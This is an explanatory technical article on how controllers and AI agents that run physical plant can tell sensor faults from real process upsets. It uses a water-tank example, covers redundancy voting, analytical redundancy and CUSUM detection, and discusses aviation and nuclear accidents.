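# Telling sensor faults from real process upsets in AI agents that control physical equipment

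## Instruments, upsets and the controllers that read them

Controllers in chemical plants, buildings and machines get information about the equipment only through instruments. An alarming reading means either that the instrument has failed or that the process has left normal operation, and the right response to one can do harm in the other. Engineers call the general task fault detection and isolation, which means noticing that something is wrong and working out which component is at fault. Human operators and fixed control logic have long shared this work. Controllers trained by machine learning now face the same problem, as do large language models that receive plant data as text and return diagnoses or commands.

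A water tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and a rim at 4 metres. Water enters and leaves at 20 cubic metres an hour, which keeps the level at 2 metres. At noon the level reading starts to climb, and by 12:15 it is 2.5 metres. The outlet valve may have jammed shut, in which case the level is rising by 2 metres an hour and the tank will overflow at one o'clock unless somebody closes the inlet. The readings would be the same if the sensor's electronics were drifting upward at that rate while the water stayed at 2 metres. Closing the inlet at 12:15 would then empty the tank by 1:15 and leave the outlet pump running dry. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than the level reading, such as the reading from a flow meter on the outlet.

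### From the water to the controller

A level reading passes through several devices before a controller uses it. Many tanks have a pressure sensor near the floor. Two metres of water above it exert a pressure of about 19.6 kilopascals, which the sensing element turns into a weak electrical signal. A transmitter amplifies the signal and scales it to a standard range, commonly a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If that range represents levels from 0 to 4 metres, a level of 2 metres produces a current of 12 milliamperes. An input card converts the current into an integer, and software converts the integer back into metres. The reading then goes to the control loop, the operators' screens and a historian, which is a database of past readings.

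A language-model agent also needs the measurements converted into text. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), the model received a summary written by software instead of the raw measurements. The summary gave trends, the distance to each operating limit and the projected time until the process would reach it. A wrong level reading would make the distance and the projected time wrong too.

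Errors can enter at every step, sometimes without a broken part. If the liquid becomes 10% lighter than water, the pressure at the floor drops and the screen shows 1.8 metres when the true level is 2 metres. A cut wire drops the current to zero, which the scaling formula converts to minus 1 metre. A program that clips negative values then displays an empty tank. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) includes a simulation of this failure on a water tank, where open wiring or a dead amplifier can drive the signal to either end of its range, and the lower end reads as a level of zero. The data system can add errors too. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an out-of-range reading that software stores as a binary code and later decodes as an extreme value.

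### Sensor faults, upsets and hazards

A sensor fault is an error in the measurement, whatever the measured quantity is doing. The table shows the main types of fault in the tank's level sensor, where *x* is the true level and *y* is the reading.

| Sensor fault | Reading | Example with the water at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | *y* = *x* + constant | 2.30 m, hour after hour |
| Drift | *y* = *x* + an error that grows with time | at 5 cm a day, 2.05 m after one day and 2.50 m after ten |
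| Freezing | *y* = constant, whatever *x* does | 2.00 m, and still 2.00 m when the water reaches 3 m |
| Spikes | *y* = *x* except at isolated instants | 2.00, 2.01, 3.90, 2.00 m |
| Excess noise | *y* = *x* + wide random scatter | scatter grows from 1 cm to 20 cm either way |
| Loss of signal | no value, or one end of the range | blank, 0 m or 4 m |

Loss of signal is usually the easiest sensor fault to notice. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, separates such fail-stop faults from those in which the device keeps sending plausible data, and notes that a frozen value can lie inside the expected range. Drift is even harder to detect. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) describes tests with artificial faults in meters that measure mixed flows, using the residual, the difference between each reading and a forecast. A sudden bias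 shifted the average residual at once, and a loss of precision widened the scatter of the residuals. Slow drift moved the average so gradually that it could be mistaken for a natural change in operating conditions.

Names for sensor faults are not fully standardized. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* uses "drift" for an offset that stays constant across the data window, which most engineers would call a bias. The two do overlap, since *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) points out that a bias can be left over from drift during earlier recordings.

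A process upset is a real departure of the physical process from normal operation, whatever its cause. The jammed outlet valve is an upset because the failed component is not an instrument and the level really is rising. Much of the technical literature uses "fault" for both sensor faults and process upsets, so a high "fault detection" score may not measure how well a method tells them apart.

Most upsets are harmless. If the inflow rises by 1 cubic metre an hour, the level rises by 10 centimetres an hour and an ordinary control loop corrects it. A hazard is a process condition that can injure people or damage equipment unless someone or something intervenes. For example, hot caustic rising towards the rim of the tank is a hazard. Sensor faults and upsets can also occur together. Liquid that boils over can flood the transmitter's housing, so the reading is wrong while the level is high.

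### Where an agent sits in the plant

Plants arrange their control in layers. In the lowest layer, regulatory control, a fast automatic loop compares the level reading with a setpoint of 2 metres and moves a valve to close the gap. Supervisory control works above these loops, changing setpoints, starting equipment or ordering a shutdown. Alhazmi describes large chemical plants whose upper layers include model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to plan control actions, and real-time optimisation, which adjusts the process towards economic targets.

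Alarms alert an operator when a reading crosses a limit, say 3 metres on the tank. The final layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic so that a failure in the ordinary controls does not disable it. On the tank it might close the inlet at 3.5 metres, an automatic protective shutdown that engineers call a trip. In most plants, a person handles what happens between the alarm and the trip. Alhazmi observes that every layer of automatic control assumes conditions the designers planned for, and that outside those conditions automation can only raise alarms and trip the plant, so the operator has to work out what is happening.

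Learned controllers, such as policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), can occupy more than one of these positions. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, the policy's output may be a tuning parameter for a conventional loop, a direct command to an actuator or a setpoint. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a learned controller at the supervisory level of a factory heating network. Every three minutes it switches boilers, generators and heat storage, while conventional local control still runs the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C during production, the old rule-based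 controller takes over. But if the sensor measuring that temperature froze at 60 °C, the learned controller would stay in control even when the real temperature was out of range.

Language models have mostly been used further from the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, sorts industrial systems into levels from field devices (0) to business networks (4 and 5). Predictive machine-learning models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

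Researchers are nonetheless testing language models closer to the equipment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) places the model at the supervisory level, where it plans and proposes recovery actions but does not alter the regulatory loops. A validator outside the agent accepts or rejects each proposal before it reaches the plant. Alhazmi's model works at a similar level and cannot move a valve directly.

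An agent's position in the control hierarchy affects how quickly a bad reading does damage. A policy that commands actuators can pass the error to a valve within one control step. A supervisory agent acts more slowly, which leaves time for checks, but the loops beneath it often use the same transmitter. If that transmitter is wrong, the agent's setpoint and the loop's valve movements are based on the same error, so their agreement is not evidence that the level reading is correct.

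### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose the tank's level reading has reached 3.2 metres and the alarm is on, but the water is really at 2 metres. If the agent trusts the reading and closes the inlet, the tank is empty an hour later. The agent could shut everything down instead, but Alhazmi notes that in a chemical plant a shutdown loses production and takes the process through stopping and restarting, when safety incidents are concentrated.

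The agent can also dismiss a true reading. Suppose it attributes the 3.2 metre reading to a transmitter that has been faulty before and leaves the inlet open. With the outlet blocked, the water will reach the rim in 24 minutes. Any rule that makes an agent more sceptical of alarming readings means it believes fewer false ones but dismisses more true ones, unless the rule brings in new evidence.

The remaining case begins with no alarm. Suppose the transmitter freezes at 2.00 metres in the morning and the outlet jams at noon. The water rises for an hour while the screen shows a normal level. A bias can have much the same effect. If the instrument reads 1 metre low, the alarm set at 3 metres sounds when the water is at 4 metres, just as it spills. A false normal reading is easy to leave out of a discussion of alarms because nothing prompts anyone to question it. Checks that start only once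 a reading looks bad will miss it. The safety system may still stop the inflow at 3.5 metres if its separate sensor works.

### How much of this runs on real equipment

As of late 2026, there is little published evidence of AI agents controlling physical plant. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built around large pretrained models. They placed 75.0% between laboratory validation and demonstration, while 9.1% showed evidence at the deployment end of the scale. Control made up only a tenth of the purposes recorded. In heating and cooling, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, found four pilots and no sustained operation among 66 studies of language models. One system they describe issues setpoints in a working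 office, and *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) cites work in which language models operated real machines by calling their functions over an industrial data protocol. But most demonstrations stay in software or simulation, as Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) point out in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, and their own agents managed a simulated wheat crop. Reinforcement learning has also run on hardware, with mixed results. The heating controller that Lademann and colleagues analyse ran stably for three days in a research factory, but its energy cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.3 under the old rules. In simulation, its energy had cost 7.2 cents, against 8.8. Alhazmi writes that no published study has measured the gap between simulated and real control for language models. All these counts cover publications, so they omit systems that companies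 run without reporting them, and Henkel and colleagues ended their search in September 2025.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Because researchers have so little plant data to share, they compare methods on simulators, especially the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It models a real chemical process at the Eastman company, which altered some details to protect its proprietary rights, according to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022). According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), gases labelled A, C, D and E react in the presence of an inert gas, B, to form the liquid products G and H and a byproduct, F. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which purifies the product.

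A controller receives 41 measurements and can adjust 12 variables, mainly valves and flows. Of the measurements, 22 are continuous and 19 are chemical compositions that arrive at intervals and with a delay. Eastman released the simulation without a control scheme, and the process is unstable without one, so every study also depends on the control loops its researchers added. The simulated plant shuts down if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if the liquid level in any of three vessels goes outside its limits.

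Experimenters can switch on 20 built-in disturbances. *SensorSCAN* counts 15 with known causes and five without. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) lists the known ones, which include sudden or random changes in feeds and cooling water, and cooling-water valves that stick. None of the 15 is a failed instrument. A good score on the standard list therefore shows that a method recognises upsets. To test whether it can tell them from sensor faults, experimenters have to add sensor faults, and Alhazmi, for one, added none. The simulated trips are also more dependable than real ones. In the version Alhazmi used, they respond to the true pressure, temperature and liquid volumes, whereas a trip in a real plant responds to a sensor, which can fail.

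## Checks on one instrument and votes among several

A plant's computers can screen a reading before comparing it with another instrument's. The simplest tests check for values or changes that would be physically impossible for the quantity being measured. These tests take little computation, run on every new reading, and catch the more obvious failures, such as cut wires and dead electronics.

### Tests on a single signal

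A range check flags values outside the limits of the instrument or the vessel. On a 4 to 20 milliampere signal, it works best on the current itself, before any scaling. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, recommends in NE 43 that a healthy transmitter keep its current between 3.8 and 20.5 milliamperes, and that one that has detected its own failure drive the current to 3.6 or below, or to 21 or above. Currents of 3.6 and 21 milliamperes would scale to minus 0.1 metres and 4.25 metres on the tank from the previous section, so the check has to come before any software that clips readings to the span from 0 to 4 metres. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION points out that engineers need calibration equipment that can produce both failure currents to test that the control system reacts.

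A rate-of-change check relies on what engineers know about how fast the process can change. On the tank, a blocked outlet raises the level by about 3.3 centimetres a minute, so a reading that jumps from 2.01 to 3.90 metres between two scans is almost certainly a spike. But if a seam in the tank wall split, the level could fall much faster than any pump could lower it. A rate limit based on normal operation will label some of the worst upsets as sensor faults, so when a reading fails the check, it is better to look at other instruments than to discard the reading.

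A frozen value should be easy to spot in live data, because ripples on the water and noise in the electronics keep the last digit of a working level sensor's reading flickering. A reading that stays at exactly 2.00 metres for ten minutes is therefore suspect. But many data historians save a new value only when the reading has moved by a set amount, so a healthy but steady signal looks frozen in the archive. An agent that reads from the historian instead of the live system may not be able to tell a steady signal from a frozen sensor.

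The last common test compares the signal's recent scatter with its usual scatter. If the tank's reading normally varies by 1 centimetre and now varies by 20, a connection may have worked loose, or the liquid may have started to boil. Too little scatter can also indicate a fault, because a plugged pipe between a vessel and its pressure sensor damps the small fluctuations that normally reach the sensor.

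### Status signals from the instrument

Many modern instruments run further tests in their own electronics, which can check things the control system can't, such as the sensing element's temperature. NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised* (2017) describes the recommendation that standardises how sensors and actuators report the results. NE 107 has four status signals besides normal operation, and Process Technology Online's *More efficient maintenance of field devices* lists their colours and explains which leave the measurement valid. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging plant data, flags each value as good, uncertain or bad, and the OPC Foundation's *Condensed Status restricted to NE 107* translates between the two schemes.

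| NE 107 status | Colour | State of the measurement | Quality flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Red | Invalid because of a malfunction | Bad |
| Function check | Orange | Temporarily invalid, for example during a test | Bad |
| Out of specification | Yellow | Doubtful: the device is outside its rated range or has found a deviation | Uncertain |
| Maintenance required | Blue | Still valid | Good |

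These flags do not directly show whether the instrument or the process is at fault. The OPC Foundation's *DeviceHealth property* defines both failure and out-of-specification statuses as ones that either the device or the process can cause. If the tank's contents overheat and boil, the transmitter may exceed its rated temperature and change its status to out of specification while the level really is climbing. An agent programmed to ignore every uncertain reading would ignore that one during the upset.

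Self-validating sensors provide more detail by returning a best estimate of the measured quantity, its uncertainty, and a status that distinguishes a live measurement from a projection of past data. On the tank, such a sensor might normally report 2.00 metres, give or take 0.01. After its sensing element failed, it might report 2.00 metres, give or take 0.30, with the margin widening each minute. A controller can use that margin directly, for instance by keeping the level further from the rim. But the margin widens only for faults that the sensor's own diagnostics can detect.

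All this information can disappear on the way to the controller. A plain current loop carries only one number. Inst Tools, a website for instrument technicians, notes that NE 107 status relies on digital communication, whereas an analogue signal can indicate a problem only by leaving its normal range. Digital systems can also lose the status after the instrument sends it. An OPC UA reading consists of a value, a status and a time stamp, but a spreadsheet export, a database with a single numeric column or a program that writes readings into a language model's prompt may copy only the value.

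When an agent receives a reading without its status, the damage depends on the number. Some software holds the last good value when a device fails, so the status turns bad while the number stays at 2.00 metres. Without the status, the tank looks healthy. The opposite error is also possible. During a function check, a technician may enter a substitute value of 3.9 metres to test the alarm, and an agent that receives only the number would reasonably close the inlet. Hourly averages can also hide a fault by combining fifty minutes of good data with ten minutes of bad data. Keeping the value, status and time together from the instrument to the agent avoids these errors and takes far less work than reconstructing the missing status afterwards.

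### Why drift and bias get through

A short calculation shows what the signal tests cannot detect. Write the reading at time *t* as

*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *b*(*t*) + *n*(*t*),

where *x* is the true level, *b* the sensor's error and *n* the ordinary noise. If *b* is a constant bias, it cancels out of the difference between two successive readings. Rate, freezing and noise checks all work on such differences or on the scatter around an average, so once a bias has set in they cannot respond to it, however large it is. The range check does use *y* itself, but with the water at 2 metres in a 4-metre tank, an error of almost 2 metres in either direction still produces a permitted value.

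Drift changes the differences between readings, but usually only slightly. At 5 centimetres a day, the reading moves by 0.0035 centimetres a minute, roughly a thousandth of the speed at which a blocked outlet would raise the water. Ordinary ripples would constantly exceed a limit tight enough to catch that. Fast drift is no easier to identify, since the readings from the sensor that drifted at 2 metres an hour in the previous section exactly matched those of a real blockage.

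The instrument's own diagnostics may not help either. When the liquid in the tank becomes 10% less dense, the transmitter still measures the pressure correctly and passes every internal test, but the level reading is wrong because it relies on an assumed density that the device cannot check. The tests also miss the error when a technician enters the wrong zero point during calibration. A wrong but believable level reading of this general kind preceded the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005.

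Processing the one signal differently cannot separate a sensor error from a real change in the level. Any record *y* fits a true level of *y* with no error just as well as a true level of *y* − *b* with an error of *b*. To choose between them, an engineer or a program needs other information about the level or the sensor.

### What the signal measures

A signal can also mislead while every part of the instrument works. On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close. Eight days later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed the valve's failure to close among six human, design and mechanical failures behind the accident.

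A control-room light was meant to show operators the valve's position, but according to BTW Media it showed only that the control system had sent an electrical command to close the valve. Coolant kept escaping until operators shut a second valve in the same line about two hours and twenty-two minutes later. The reactor core partially melted. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls the accident the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

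None of the tests above would have helped, because the light correctly indicated the command. The valve itself had failed, so this was a process upset with no sensor fault. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the missing position indicator among the causes and adds that a command to close is not an adequate proxy for a position indicator. Other instruments showed signs of the leak. BTW Media mentions unusually hot drain piping, falling coolant pressure, a filling sump and rising radiation in the containment building.

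The same substitution is common in ordinary plant data. A tag called "outlet valve position" may hold the opening that the controller requested rather than the measured one. On the tank at 12:15, such a tag would still read "open" even though the valve was jammed shut, and an agent that treated it as a measurement would wrongly conclude that the level sensor was drifting. A language model has little information beyond the tag's name unless someone describes the signal. A policy trained on historical data has a related weakness, because it learns how the process responds to commands when the valves work. For both kinds of agent, the plant's documentation has to record what each signal physically measures and where.

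### Two sensors and the Boeing 737 MAX

The most direct way to find a biased sensor is to install another one beside it. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but an automatic function called MCAS used only one of them at a time. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the measured angle was too high. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Investigators for the US House Transportation Committee (2020) described MCAS as a key contributing factor in both crashes.

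Indonesia's official inquiry into the Lion Air accident listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of them, that MCAS was "designed to rely on a single AOA (Angle of Attack) sensor". FAA (2020), the US regulator's review of the redesigned aircraft, listed the same reliance first among the safety issues. The Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high, but its readings still rose and fell with the aircraft's movements, as a biased sensor's do. A freezing check or a noise check would therefore have missed the fault, while subtracting one sensor's reading from the other's would have revealed it.

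The redesign makes that comparison. The required changes listed in FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* include new flight-control software and an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* reports that MCAS now ignores the angle-of-attack data if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and that it can push the nose down only once per high-angle event.

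With two sensors, a system can detect a fault but can't isolate it to one of them. The new software therefore stops using both when they disagree, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The tank still needs a level reading, because if one transmitter reads 2.0 metres and its twin reads 3.2, water keeps flowing in while somebody works out which is right. A controller could act on the higher reading, which protects against overflow but risks running the pump dry.

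### How votes trade missed hazards against needless trips

When two sensors disagree, a third usually shows which one is faulty. If two transmitters read 2.0 metres and the third reads 3.2, the third is probably wrong. Safety engineers describe such arrangements by how many sensors must indicate danger before the system trips. In a one-out-of-two vote, either sensor can stop the inflow. A two-out-of-two vote needs both, and a two-out-of-three vote needs any two.

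Suppose each sensor has a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of 0.01 a year. On average, a sensor then fails once in a hundred years in a way that stops it from reporting a high level, and nobody finds out until technicians test it. If they test it once a year and failures are equally likely at any time of year, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that a given sensor has failed when the water rises is therefore 0.01 × ½, or 0.5%.

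A two-out-of-three vote misses the hazard when at least two sensors are dead. At time *t* after a test, the probability that a particular pair has failed is about (λ*t*)², which averages λ²*T*²/3 over a test interval *T*. Three sensors form three pairs, so the total is λ²*T*², or 0.01%. Squaring the 0.5% would give only λ²*T*²/4 for each pair, which is too low because sensors tested on the same day are most likely to be dead at the same time, just before the next test.

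That figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single cause, such as icing or a shared calibration error, that disables several instruments together. Suppose 10% of the dangerous failures have a common cause. The independent rate falls to 0.009 a year, so the independent term is 0.009², or 0.008%. The shared failures behave like those of one sensor with a rate of 0.001 a year, so the common-cause term is 0.001 × ½, or 0.05%, which is six times the independent term.

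These formulas are simplified from those in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the full versions, which also include repair times and failures that diagnostics catch between tests. The table applies the simplified formulas to each voting scheme. Its last column assumes that each sensor also produces false high readings at a rate of 0.01 a year, again with 10% from shared causes, and that technicians repair an obviously wrong sensor within a few days.

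| Vote | Chance of missing the hazard | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.5% | One in 100 years |
| One out of two | 0.053% | One in about 50 years |
| Two out of two | 1% | One in about 1,000 years |
| Two out of three | 0.058% | One in about 1,000 years |

One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest hazards but trips the plant most often. Two-out-of-two voting, which requires both sensors to agree, trips it least often but misses the most hazards, more than a single sensor would. Two-out-of-three voting misses nearly as few hazards as the first and causes nearly as few trips as the second, so it is popular where accidents and shutdowns are both expensive.

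With the rates in this example, the common-cause term is larger when the shared portion exceeds about 2%, and extra sensors of the same type then help very little. A fourth transmitter from the same manufacturer, mounted on the same pipe and calibrated by the same technician, would reduce the 0.008% from independent failures but not the 0.05% from common causes. Different measuring principles, separate connections to the tank and calibration on different days reduce the shared portion.

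Engineers disagree about how to count that portion. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* explains that in the standard model behind the IEC formulas, a common cause disables every sensor in the group. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, reasoning that a larger group contains more combinations of sensors that can fail together. His formula gives 0.11% for the example instead of 0.058%. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by factors of ten, with a boundary at 0.1%, so the choice of model alone could move these sensors from one grade to the next. Most plants also don't measure the 10%. Engineers generally estimate it from checklists about separation, diversity and maintenance, so the second decimal place in such results is not very reliable.

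Control loops need a number rather than a yes or no, and many use the median of three readings. For readings of 2.00, 2.02 and 3.90 metres, the median is 2.02, while the average is 2.64. One bad reading cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. The median is above a given limit exactly when at least two of the three readings are, so median selection has the same strengths as two-out-of-three voting and fails under the same conditions.

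Both fail when two sensors go wrong in the same direction. If three pressure transmitters measure the level in a tank and the liquid becomes 10% lighter, all three will read 1.8 metres when the level is 2 metres, though none of them is faulty. Their agreement is then evidence only that they measure the same pressure.

### When the majority is wrong

Airbus A320-family aircraft carry three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow. On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany left Perpignan, France, on a flight to check its systems before its return to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Albright (2016), a pilot who writes about accidents, reproduces the French investigation bureau BEA's findings that water had entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze as the aircraft cruised at 32,000 feet.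 The vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that they did not move again before the crash.

The aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning of the blockage because the two sensors had stopped at almost the same time and at almost the same angle. Nearly 40 minutes later, the pilots began a check of the automatic stall protection. The procedure was to slow down until the protection intervened, but it never did, because the frozen sensors kept indicating a normal cruising angle however slowly the aircraft flew. They also made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays too low. The third sensor still worked and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The crew lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute later, killing all seven people aboard.

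The frozen sensors explain why the protection failed, but the accident had other causes too. The BEA's statement of the cause, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives quotes, also includes an improvised demonstration at low height and the crew not using the minimum speeds in its check programme. During the recovery, nobody moved the stabiliser back from its full nose-up position.

A later incident shows how two frozen sensors can override a working one. In November 2014, sensors 1 and 2 of an Airbus A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people aboard. According to the German investigators (BFU, 2015), the flight computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that differs too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two in later calculations.

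That comparison can reject the only healthy sensor. Suppose the first two have frozen at 4 degrees and the true angle rises to 10. The average is then 6, so each frozen sensor is 2 degrees from it and the correct one is 4 degrees from it. Whatever the true angle, the correct sensor is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so the computers reject it first. On the XL Airways aircraft, the same logic would have kept the third sensor from restoring the protection, even though that sensor still worked well enough to trigger the stall warning.

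On the A321, the same fault had the opposite effect. The protection intervenes at a lower angle as an aircraft flies faster, and during the climb that threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, just below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to recover from a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. It was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, and the captain had to pull the stick fully back to stop the descent. About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected sensor 3, which was the only sensor giving a correct reading.

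The mistaken vote also led to a wrong diagnosis. The aircraft's fault display named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground, exchanging text messages with the crew, suggested switching off the unit that processed its signal if necessary. The crew tried this and nothing changed. The technicians suspected that the other two sensors had frozen only after they looked at the angle readings. The crew then switched off the unit for one of those sensors, which disabled the protection 55 minutes after the trouble began. Airbus's interim procedure for later flights was to switch off two of the three units, which removes the protection without requiring the pilots to work out which sensor is correct.

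Sensors that fail from a shared cause do not always agree. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals obstructed the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight-control system rejected the unreliable data, as its designers intended. This kept the computers from acting on bad data, but it left the pilots with the harder task of flying without that data, and they had a few minutes to understand what had happened. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

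A disagreement between sensors does not always identify the faulty instrument. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated an A320 flight on which the airspeed readings briefly disagreed. By the time the crew got to the alert, the airspeeds agreed again, so the pilots concluded that the angle-of-attack sensors were at fault. Their procedure cautioned that such a fault could cause false stall warnings. The pilots then disregarded a real stall warning during the approach.

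On the XL Airways flight, one comparison did expose the frozen vanes. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight both from the angle of attack and by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. With two vanes stuck, the estimates diverged, and a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display. According to the BEA findings that Albright reproduces, the crew did not notice it.

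## Comparing readings with physical balances and models

The weight check that exposed the frozen vanes on the XL Airways flight compared instruments that measure different things. Engineers call this analytical redundancy, checking an instrument against others of a different kind through a known physical relation. Sharifi (2009), in *Sensor Fault Diagnosis Using Principal Component Analysis*, contrasts it with physical redundancy, in which several sensors measure the same variable. Many systems have no room for duplicate sensors, and each duplicate adds maintenance costs.

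### A balance for the tank

The water tank has such a relation because water that enters must either leave or raise the level. With a floor area of 10 square metres,

10 × (rate of rise of the level) = inflow − outflow,

where the rate is in metres an hour and the flows are in cubic metres an hour. At 12:15 in the original example, the level reading was climbing by 2 metres an hour. If the outlet valve has jammed shut, a flow meter on the outlet reads zero. Both sides of the equation then equal 20, so the readings agree and the water really is rising. If the outlet meter still reads 20, the right side is zero and the level reading is probably false.

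A parity relation is an equation that healthy readings should satisfy. The difference between its two sides is a residual, calculated here from other instruments' readings instead of a forecast. Apart from noise, the residual stays near zero while the instruments work and the equation holds.

Engineers developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for aircraft and much of it at MIT. In 1971, Richard Beard designed filters whose errors reveal which component has failed. Alan Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covered methods ranging from such filters to statistical tests on the errors of ordinary filters. Chow (1980), in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, extended parity relations from readings taken at one instant to readings taken at different times. He called the older form direct redundancy. For example, when four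 accelerometers measure acceleration in three dimensions, any three predict the fourth. Temporal redundancy links readings over time, as when a vehicle's current velocity and acceleration determine its velocity a moment later. The tank's balance has the same form, with level in place of velocity and net inflow in place of acceleration.

### Three ways to compute a residual

Chow uses the velocity example to compare three ways of turning a temporal relation into a residual. On the tank, with a reading every minute, the relation is

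next level = present level + (inflow − outflow) / 600.

The most direct method subtracts the predicted change in level from the measured change. If the level sensor develops a sudden bias of 30 centimetres, this difference, called the residual, jumps to 30 centimetres for one minute. It then returns to zero because both readings in the next subtraction contain the same bias, so a program that misses that minute gets no further evidence of the fault from this method.

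Another method starts from one trusted level reading and predicts the level from the flow meters alone. The bias now stays visible, but small errors in the flow meters build up. An error of 0.1 cubic metres an hour, half a percent of the flow, moves the prediction by 24 centimetres in a day. The prediction therefore has to be restarted regularly from a fresh level reading, which may be wrong by then.

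An observer is a compromise. It runs the same prediction but corrects it at each step by a fraction *K* of the latest residual:

next prediction = present prediction + (inflow − outflow) / 600 + *K* × residual.

The correction keeps flow-meter errors from accumulating without limit. It also makes the prediction follow a biased sensor, so with *K* = 0.1 the 30-centimetre residual shrinks to 10 centimetres within ten minutes.

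| Method | Level reading jumps by 30 cm | Inflow meter reads 1 m³/h low |
|---|---|---|
| Parity relation | 30 cm for one minute, then zero | Constant 0.17 cm |
| Prediction from flow meters alone | Constant 30 cm | Grows by 10 cm an hour |
| Observer with *K* = 0.1 | 30 cm, fading to 10 cm after ten minutes | Settles at 1.7 cm |

A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates *K* from the expected noise. A value of 0.1 suits a sensor whose readings scatter by 1 centimetre and a tank whose level wanders by about 1 millimetre a minute for reasons the flow meters don't capture. Engineers call the filter's residuals innovations. When the model is right and nothing has failed, the innovations average zero and can't be predicted from earlier ones, so they are easy to test statistically.

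### Deciding that a residual is not noise

Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide failure detection into generating residuals and making decisions from them. Decisions are hardest when the fault is small. In the table, the observer's residual of 1.7 centimetres is not much larger than the sensor's ordinary scatter.

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single residual crosses a threshold. A threshold of 3 centimetres would catch the flow-meter error quickly, but noise alone would cross it about every eight hours. Raising the threshold to 4.6 centimetres would cut false alarms to about one every four months, but the flow-meter error would then take about seven hours on average to trigger an alarm, and the water could rise 70 centimetres in that time.

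A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does much better by adding up weak evidence. In the version that Gustafsson and Wahlberg (2005), in *Change detection methods for change in the mean*, present, the program subtracts a small allowance ν from each residual *r*, adds the result to a running total *g*, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

*g*(*t*) = max(0, *g*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*) − ν).

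The test raises an alarm when *g* passes a limit. Noise averages zero, so the allowance pulls the total down over time, while a lasting offset larger than ν pushes it up. With an allowance of 0.83 centimetres and a limit of 7, the tank would again have about one false alarm in four months, but the test would usually detect the flow-meter error within half an hour. The last time the total was zero also provides an estimate of when the trouble began. A second sum with the signs reversed detects negative offsets.

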